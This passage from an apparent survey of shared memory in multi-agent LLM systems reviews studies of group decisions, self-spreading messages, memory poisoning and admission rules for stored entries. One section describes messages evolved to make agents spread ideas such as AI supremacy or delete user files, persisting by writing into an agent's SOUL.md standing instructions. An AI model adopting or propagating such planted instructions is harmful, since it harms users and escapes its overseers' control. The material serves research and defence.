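In the second test, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts that only individual agents knew showed that the other option was better. For the group to choose correctly, an agent had to realize that its own information mattered and mention it, and the others had to let it outweigh what they already agreed on.

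Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17 to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. Single agents that received all the facts were right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence well. Their groups failed because the agents didn't share the decisive facts or didn't give them enough weight. Each model took part in 400 discussions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

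An agent that always follows the majority would do well against the liar in the first test, because three scouts are honest. It would choose the wrong job candidate in the second test, where it should believe the source that disagrees with the rest. An agent that readily believes a lone dissenter would choose the right candidate but be fooled by the liar. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one failure and worsen the other.

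An agent could tell the two cases apart because the liar contradicts what other scouts have observed, while the agent with the decisive fact contradicts only the conclusion the others have drawn. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so an agent can be careful about liars and still listen to the only agent that has a decisive fact.

A reader has to know which agent observed what to tell these cases apart. In the invoice notes, B's finding about the backup is true, but A, C and E all blame the time limit. If the notes don't record that C relied on A, a reader sees three agents against one, and an agent that follows the majority will reject B's finding.

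### Self-propagating ideas

A wrong diagnosis spreads only because later agents happen to find it useful. Some entries also contain instructions to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals of this kind, which lead the agents that adopt them to spread them. They used a language model to write many versions of each message, and repeatedly kept and altered the ones that spread best.

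In the first experiment, six agents worked on a coding project in one shared environment. One of them had instructions to spread an idea and could only send messages. The ideas ranged from concern for whales to AI supremacy over humans. After 30 turns each, the other agents wrote down what they wanted to remember. A language model judged these notes, and an agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the idea.

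Harmless ideas spread among agents on most of the models tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

The second experiment tested whether a message could persist through a long chain of agents. Each message told agents to carry out an action, such as creating an advertisement for a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files, and then pass the message on. Each agent worked on its own machine and had a short conversation with another agent. The researchers then erased its context, so the message could persist only in the agent's files. One of these files, SOUL.md, held the agent's standing instructions, and the software inserted it into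 the prompt at the start of every session.

| Where the message was stored | Share of infected agents | Passed it on successfully | Failed because the infected agent didn't pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% |

If an infected agent passes a message on with probability *p* at each meeting, the message tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. Weighting the two rows by their share of infected agents gives a *p* of about 0.5, so it would be enough for each agent to meet three new ones. The rates stayed fairly stable after a small drop at the second step of the chain.

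The location of the message mattered because agents often ignored or overlooked it when it was in an ordinary file. An honest mistake would probably also do more damage in instructions that every agent receives automatically than in an archive that agents have to search.

Broad ideas were harder to preserve than specific actions because agents retold them in their own words. In one chain, a message about American dominance became one about the type of computer the agents were running on. The most durable messages included an instruction to copy the text exactly.

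Models differed a lot in resistance, and the more capable ones weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the second experiment, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions, as a warning, protected it almost completely, even when the researchers developed new messages to overcome the warning. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message.

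Papadopoulos and colleagues consider such ideas a real but currently limited risk. Most agents in the second experiment had little else to do and could rewrite their own standing instructions, which made it easier for the ideas to spread. The same methods failed in a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where other posts diluted the message and the agents were more suspicious. The researchers found several attempts to spread such messages on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

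### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can plant a false entry without direct access to the memory. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker poisoned a shared memory by asking the agent ordinary questions. The entry may have no effect until another user asks about a related subject, long after the attacker has left.

Planted entries can spread the same way as honest mistakes, but an attacker can choose wording that agents are likely to retrieve and believe. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how honest agents can accept a fabricated claim, remember it and publish it again. Blocking the attacker may therefore not be enough, because the claim can survive in entries that honest agents wrote.

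## What should a shared memory refuse to store?

Locks and other write restrictions keep writes in order, but they protect A's wrong guess in the invoice notes just as they protect B's true finding. To keep the guess out, the memory needs an admission rule, which is a test that a proposed entry must pass before it is stored.

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that access control determines who can read or write an entry, but someone still has to choose which entries become shared and permanent.

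### Checking an entry against its source

One approach is to ask a language model whether the source supports the entry. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, do this each time an agent extracts a fact from a text:

1. The gate gives a model the fact and the relevant source text.
2. The model rates how strongly the text supports the fact, from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), without using outside knowledge.
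3. The gate repeats this *K* times and averages the ratings *s*<sub>k</sub>.
4. It stores the fact only if the average reaches a threshold τ:

(1/*K*) Σ<sub>k</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub> ≥ τ

Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. They tested the gate on two collections of conversations, LoCoMo and MSC. For each true fact, a model wrote a false version with one detail changed, such as the country somebody had moved from, so half of the proposed facts were false. The table shows the results with the model Qwen2.5-32B. The last column is calculated from the others.

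| Conversations | False share of stored facts, no gate | With gate | Correct facts refused | False facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 50% | 34.1% | 42% | about 30% |
| MSC | 50% | 36.7% | 7% | about 54% |

Zhang and Li report that contamination fell by 31.8% and 26.6% relative to the original 50%, so at least a third of the stored facts were still false. A stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, lowered the false share on LoCoMo to 19% but also refused 32% of the correct facts. Current models may do better still. The collections are small, with 50 and 41 pairs of facts.

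The gate refused so many correct facts on LoCoMo because the conversations often only implied them or spread them over many messages. In the invoice notes, "The test ended with a database timeout" would pass easily because it is a line in the log. But the gate might refuse B's finding, the most useful entry, because it combines the backup schedule with the time of the test and no single document states it.

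The test also favored the gate because Zhang and Li put the correct facts into memory beforehand. The gate searched that memory for supporting text, so it could compare each false version with the true one. If a memory already contained A's wrong diagnosis instead, the same comparison could count against B.

### What if the model is consistently wrong?

The five ratings will probably share any misreading of the source, as five identical agents would, and their average will then be high. Zhang and Li acknowledge that a model may repeatedly approve a plausible but wrong claim when judging it takes knowledge that isn't in the source.

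Their results suggest that repeating the rating adds little. On short invented texts with Qwen, 6.9% of the stored facts were false after one rating and 5.6% after ten. Most of the benefit came from checking the source at all.

The gate can catch a simple error, such as a year that the source plainly contradicts. With the recommended settings, it reduced the share of stored facts that were false to 1.2% on the invented texts and refused no correct facts. But those texts were unambiguous, and the procedure for making false versions could add the words "which is incorrect" to a sentence.

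It can't catch an error in the source, and it probably won't catch A's mistake, because another copy of the model may well make the same one. Moving the backup and running the test again would be a much better check.

### Who may read an entry?

A true entry can still do harm if the wrong agent reads it. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), multi-agent frameworks usually either share all memory, which exposes private information, or isolate each agent's memory completely. The survey suggests role-based permissions as a compromise. For example, a project manager agent could read summaries of a programmer agent's work but not the code changes.

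Some designs already go in this direction. *AIM* (2026), a paper on privacy in shared memory, describes an earlier system, Collaborative Memory (2025), which has a private store and a shared one. The system represents permissions as a bipartite graph linking users to agents, so it can record that an agent may work for one user but not another.

*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) also restricts the kinds of material stored, keeping task specifications, settings, finished work and earlier versions in its shared workspaces, but never conversations, reasoning or logs of tool use. Owners control the whole workspace, stewards can edit the work and the specifications, and viewers can only read, ask questions and add their own data. Excluding reasoning would keep many passing guesses out of the memory, but it would also remove the evidence a later reader needs to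 find out how an agent reached its conclusion.

Software can't infer permissions from an entry's text. *MAP-Graph* (2026) therefore gives each entry an owner, a visibility setting and references to the sources and earlier entries it was based on. Otherwise, a search may return a relevant entry even though somebody has withdrawn the earlier entry it relied on.

### Four failures in a working memory service

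Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested such controls on MemClaw, a commercial memory service that they built themselves. They distinguish four kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorized leakage:** a customer-support agent retrieves notes meant only for finance agents.
- **Stale propagation:** one agent updates a customer's address, but other agents go on retrieving the old one.
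- **Contradiction persistence:** two incompatible entries stay in the memory, and readers can't tell which one applies.
- **Provenance collapse:** an agent retrieves a fact but can't find out who wrote it or where it came from.

MemClaw first searches for entries with a similar meaning. It then removes those the agent may not see, takes account of which entries newer ones have replaced, adds information about their origin and ranks the rest. Margalit and colleagues tested the live service for each failure:

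| Failure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | An agent requests another group's entry by its ID without the required permission | The request succeeded; after a fix, 0 of 36 did |
| Stale propagation | Agents search for a new entry from their own group | Found in 117 of 120 cases |
| Contradiction | Two entries give different values for the same property | The newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases where the service accepted both |
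| Provenance | The test program traces a chain of four entries back to the first | Correct for all 50 chains |

The service correctly identified the agent making the request, but the code that fetched entries by ID leaked them because it checked only whether the agent belonged to the right customer, not whether its group and permissions allowed access. The developers fixed this the day after the measurement.

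Search also leaked protected entries, which appeared in 72 of 164 searches that should have found nothing. The agents in this test used a key with access to the customer's whole memory, so the result doesn't show how often an agent with a restricted key would see such entries. In a separate test, agents from other groups made 80 searches and found none of the protected entries. Margalit and colleagues don't explain the difference.

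The contradiction test showed that MemClaw's duplicate filter can interfere with its detection of contradictions. The filter rejects a new entry if it is too similar to an existing one, but a correction often resembles the sentence it corrects. If the memory says "The backup starts at 4 a.m.", the filter may reject "The backup starts at 2 a.m." as a duplicate before the service can recognize the contradiction. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries in the test, partly because the test program had produced too many identical sentences. Margalit and colleagues recommend checking for contradictions first, or loosening the filter for entries that state their subject, property and value separately.

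None of this establishes that an entry is true. Replacing older entries with newer ones works well for a backup time, which changes, but badly for a diagnosis, because A's guess could replace B's finding just by arriving later. The provenance test also relied on each entry naming the one it came from, and C's entry may not name A's.

Deleting entries is also difficult. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 91 long episodes and 2,218 checks, tests whether memory systems can remain useful, respect permissions and honor requests to forget. It found a consistent tension between these three aims. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns that even a low leakage rate in tests doesn't justify using a shared memory without access control and a privacy review. It adds that users need to be able to inspect and delete what agents have learned from them.

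### When five reports count as one

Many systems treat repetition as a sign that an entry is reliable. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, argue that agents may repeat a claim because they copied it, used the same tool or received the same prompt. Their system, GovMem, works as follows:

1. It combines similar observations into one proposed entry, but keeps a record of each observation's source, prompt, environment and earlier events.
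2. It groups observations that have a prompt, tool, source or intermediate result in common. Observations in the same group don't count as independent votes.
3. It searches for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies, for example to which project or software version.
4. It stores the entry, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

Suppose the five invoice agents work on separate machines and all report that the time limit is too short. GovMem treats their reports as a single group because they come from the same prompt and are based on the same log, whereas a system that counts repetitions would count them as five votes.

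Counting the five agents as one is closer to the truth than counting them as five, but somewhat too strict, because five identical agents had an effective sample size of 1.8 at the success rates used earlier. The grouping also discounts correct findings, so if B and D both discover the lock, their agreement counts for little because they had the same prompt. The grouping doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. It only keeps GovMem from storing one merely because several agents agree on it.

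Qi and colleagues measured the false promotion rate, the share of automatically stored entries that the system should not have stored. On synthetic cases, the rate was 59.7% for a rule that counted repetitions and 4.0% for GovMem. GovMem still stored 96% of the valid entries and sent 15% of all proposals to review. But the synthetic cases were favourable to GovMem because they included the kinds of information it uses.

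Counting distinct sources instead of repetitions didn't help in these tests. It had a false promotion rate of 62.5% and missed half of the valid entries. Several documents can look like separate sources even when they all repeat the same mistake.

### Is GovMem better than a simple rule?

The researchers also had people label 120 proposed entries from their own project's agent records and reports. The labelers judged 67 safe to store. The table compares GovMem's method with four alternatives.

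| Rule | Unsafe share of stored entries | Safe entries stored | Proposals sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Review all correlated evidence | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem stored only 31 entries automatically, one of which was unsafe. All the safe entries it didn't store went to review, so none was lost as long as somebody had time to read them. On the 35 proposals reserved for testing, 11.1% of the entries GovMem stored automatically were unsafe, compared with 40% for the source and scope check. The uncertainty range for GovMem's figure was 0 to 37.5%.

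The simple rule in the fourth row sends a proposal to review whenever its evidence is not independent, and applies the source and scope check to the rest. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it was practically as safe as GovMem, stored nearly twice as many of the safe entries and needed less review. GovMem's more detailed records may help with later audits, but someone who only wants to keep unsafe entries out should probably start with the simple rule. GPT-5.5 is also a reasonable choice where a few more errors are acceptable, since it needed the least review of the three safer methods.

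The labels favour rules based on whether evidence is correlated. Annotators could call an entry safe only if its evidence was independent or someone had explicitly verified it. A true claim that several agents had copied from one document could therefore count as unsafe. This is sensible for deciding what to store automatically, but it means the test partly measures how closely a rule matches the annotators' instructions.

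There is also very little direct evidence about identical prompts. In a breakdown of 83 proposals, only four involved a shared prompt. None of the four was safe to store automatically, and GovMem sent them all to review. Of the 46 proposals with independent evidence, 15% were unsafe. The difference is in the expected direction, but four cases are weak evidence.

### Why none of 133 outside entries passed

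GovMem did much worse with records from other projects. Qi and colleagues collected proposed entries from runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. In two initial trials with partly automatic labels, GovMem's method stored no unsafe entries. The researchers then assembled a harder set of 361 proposed entries, and two people reviewed 133 of them.

They judged none of the 133 entries safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. The rejected entries included all 11 that had passed an additional check for signs of verification. That check often counted routine test output, warnings or lists of files as evidence that a claim was true. Other entries described what an agent had tried on one task, or recorded a failed repair as if it were general knowledge about the project.

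This doesn't mean that coding agents never produce anything worth storing, because the researchers chose the 133 entries for being important or doubtful. GovMem had approved 72 of them, but those 72 already looked suspicious. The reviewers also gave the same label only 59% of the time at first. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject an entry or review it further, and no entry initially got approval from both.

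Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a passing test proves whatever the agent writes next to it, as Agent F's successful export illustrated. Qi and colleagues planned an experiment on whether wrongly stored entries mislead later agents, but they have not run it.

### Eight admission rules compared

Li and colleagues, whose September 2026 benchmark showed how readily agents repeat an uncontested false entry, ran such an experiment. An admission rule determined which of the agents' proposed entries the rest of the team could read. The rule could use each proposed claim, the sources the agent cited for it and the entries already in memory, but not the correct answer. At the end, another agent answered a question using only the memory.

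The researchers compared eight rules with four models, using 100 configurations of invented scenarios for each. The results for Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four, include these:

| Rule | False claims stored | True claims stored | False final answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 100% | 44% | 73% |
| Require a supporting source and no contradiction | 67% | 53% | 41% | 62% |
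| Ask Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Require two independent sources | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| Review all correlated evidence | 33% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| Require an authoritative source and no contradiction | 12% | 35% | 6% | 60% |

The last column covers only scenarios that had a correct answer. One of the two remaining rules stores nothing, so it prevents all answers, whether false or correct. The other, DEPEN, estimates which sources copy each other. It did about as well as requiring two independent sources.

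Claude was a cautious judge, but it barely separated true claims from false ones, storing almost the same share of each. In a separate test with 400 prepared cases, it wrongly approved 7.7% of the claims it should have held back, compared with 23 to 29% for the three smaller models. But it withheld so much that it chose the prescribed action in only 41% of cases, slightly less often than the smaller models. Two simple statistical models trained on similar cases reached about 65%, so the available information contained clues that the judges did not use.

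Requiring an authoritative source worked best, but the scenarios suited this rule. In two types of scenario, a trustworthy official document confirmed the truth, and the final answers were correct 90% of the time. In a third type, which had no such document, the final answers were never correct. The invoice agents have no official document that names the cause, so this rule would probably keep both A's guess and B's finding out of the memory.

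In the table, the two rules that check for independent evidence stored a larger share of false claims than of true ones, partly because of the mix of scenarios. Claims passed these rules only in the scenarios with two sources, which included 20 with a reworded copy of a false claim and 10 with independent support for a true one.

### Copies in other words

More seriously, the rules didn't recognize these reworded copies. Li and colleagues gave an agent a false claim and a second source that either repeated it verbatim or reworded it. In some cases, they also labelled the reworded copy as an official document. The table gives the share of final answers that were false, across all four models.

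| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Ask the same model | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Require two independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Review all correlated evidence | 0% | 72% | 72% |
| Require an authoritative source and no contradiction | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The rule of reviewing all correlated evidence did well in GovMem's tests, where the claims came with a record of their dependencies. Here it had to rely mostly on the similarity of the texts to detect copying, and it failed when the wording changed. Language models often reword what they read, so a system needs a record of what each agent read in order to discount copies. Asking the agents isn't enough. Li and colleagues told them to name any shared entry a claim relied on, but the Qwen agents never named one in the 60 basic scenarios.

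Comparing meanings instead of wording helped considerably. In tests with Qwen and Claude, a rule that used another language model to decide whether two texts implied each other stored only 10% of the reworded false claims. However, it also stored only 15% of the reworded true claims.

Knowing exactly who copied whom isn't enough to determine which claims are true. Li and colleagues tested one rule using the actual record of copying. It rejected every copied claim, whether true or false. Among claims supported by two independent sources, it stored 95% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones.

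The five invoice agents on separate machines present the same problem. None copied another, so a record of copying would make them look like five independent sources. GovMem's grouping by prompt would at least raise a warning. The benchmark doesn't test this case, because its agents receive different documents and the researchers decide in advance which documents are copies of which.

### Two existing defences and the lack of corrections

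Li and colleagues also tested parts of two existing systems. One of them, the memory software Mem0, merges repeated entries. With Claude's agents, it merged 39% of what it received, but half of the scenarios still ended with a false entry in memory, the same as without Mem0. Removing duplicates shortens a memory and may keep a false claim from appearing to have several supporters, but one remaining copy is enough to mislead a reader.

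A-MemGuard defends against planted entries by comparing a claim with the sources the agent cites and with related entries. It rejected none of the false claims from Claude's agents, because each had a source that supported it, and it held back about a third of the true ones. ConsistencyGate would probably have a similar problem here, since it also checks a fact against a text that may be wrong.

The memory allowed rules to challenge, downgrade or replace stored entries in every round, but no rule in the comparison did so, and all 1,695 false entries stayed until the end. The benchmark therefore measures how well rules work when they check each claim only once, before storing it. A system that marks new entries as unconfirmed and reconsiders them when new evidence arrives might do better. In the invoice notes, A's line could then stay visible as a guess until someone tested it, and B's discovery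 of the backup would be a reason to withdraw it.
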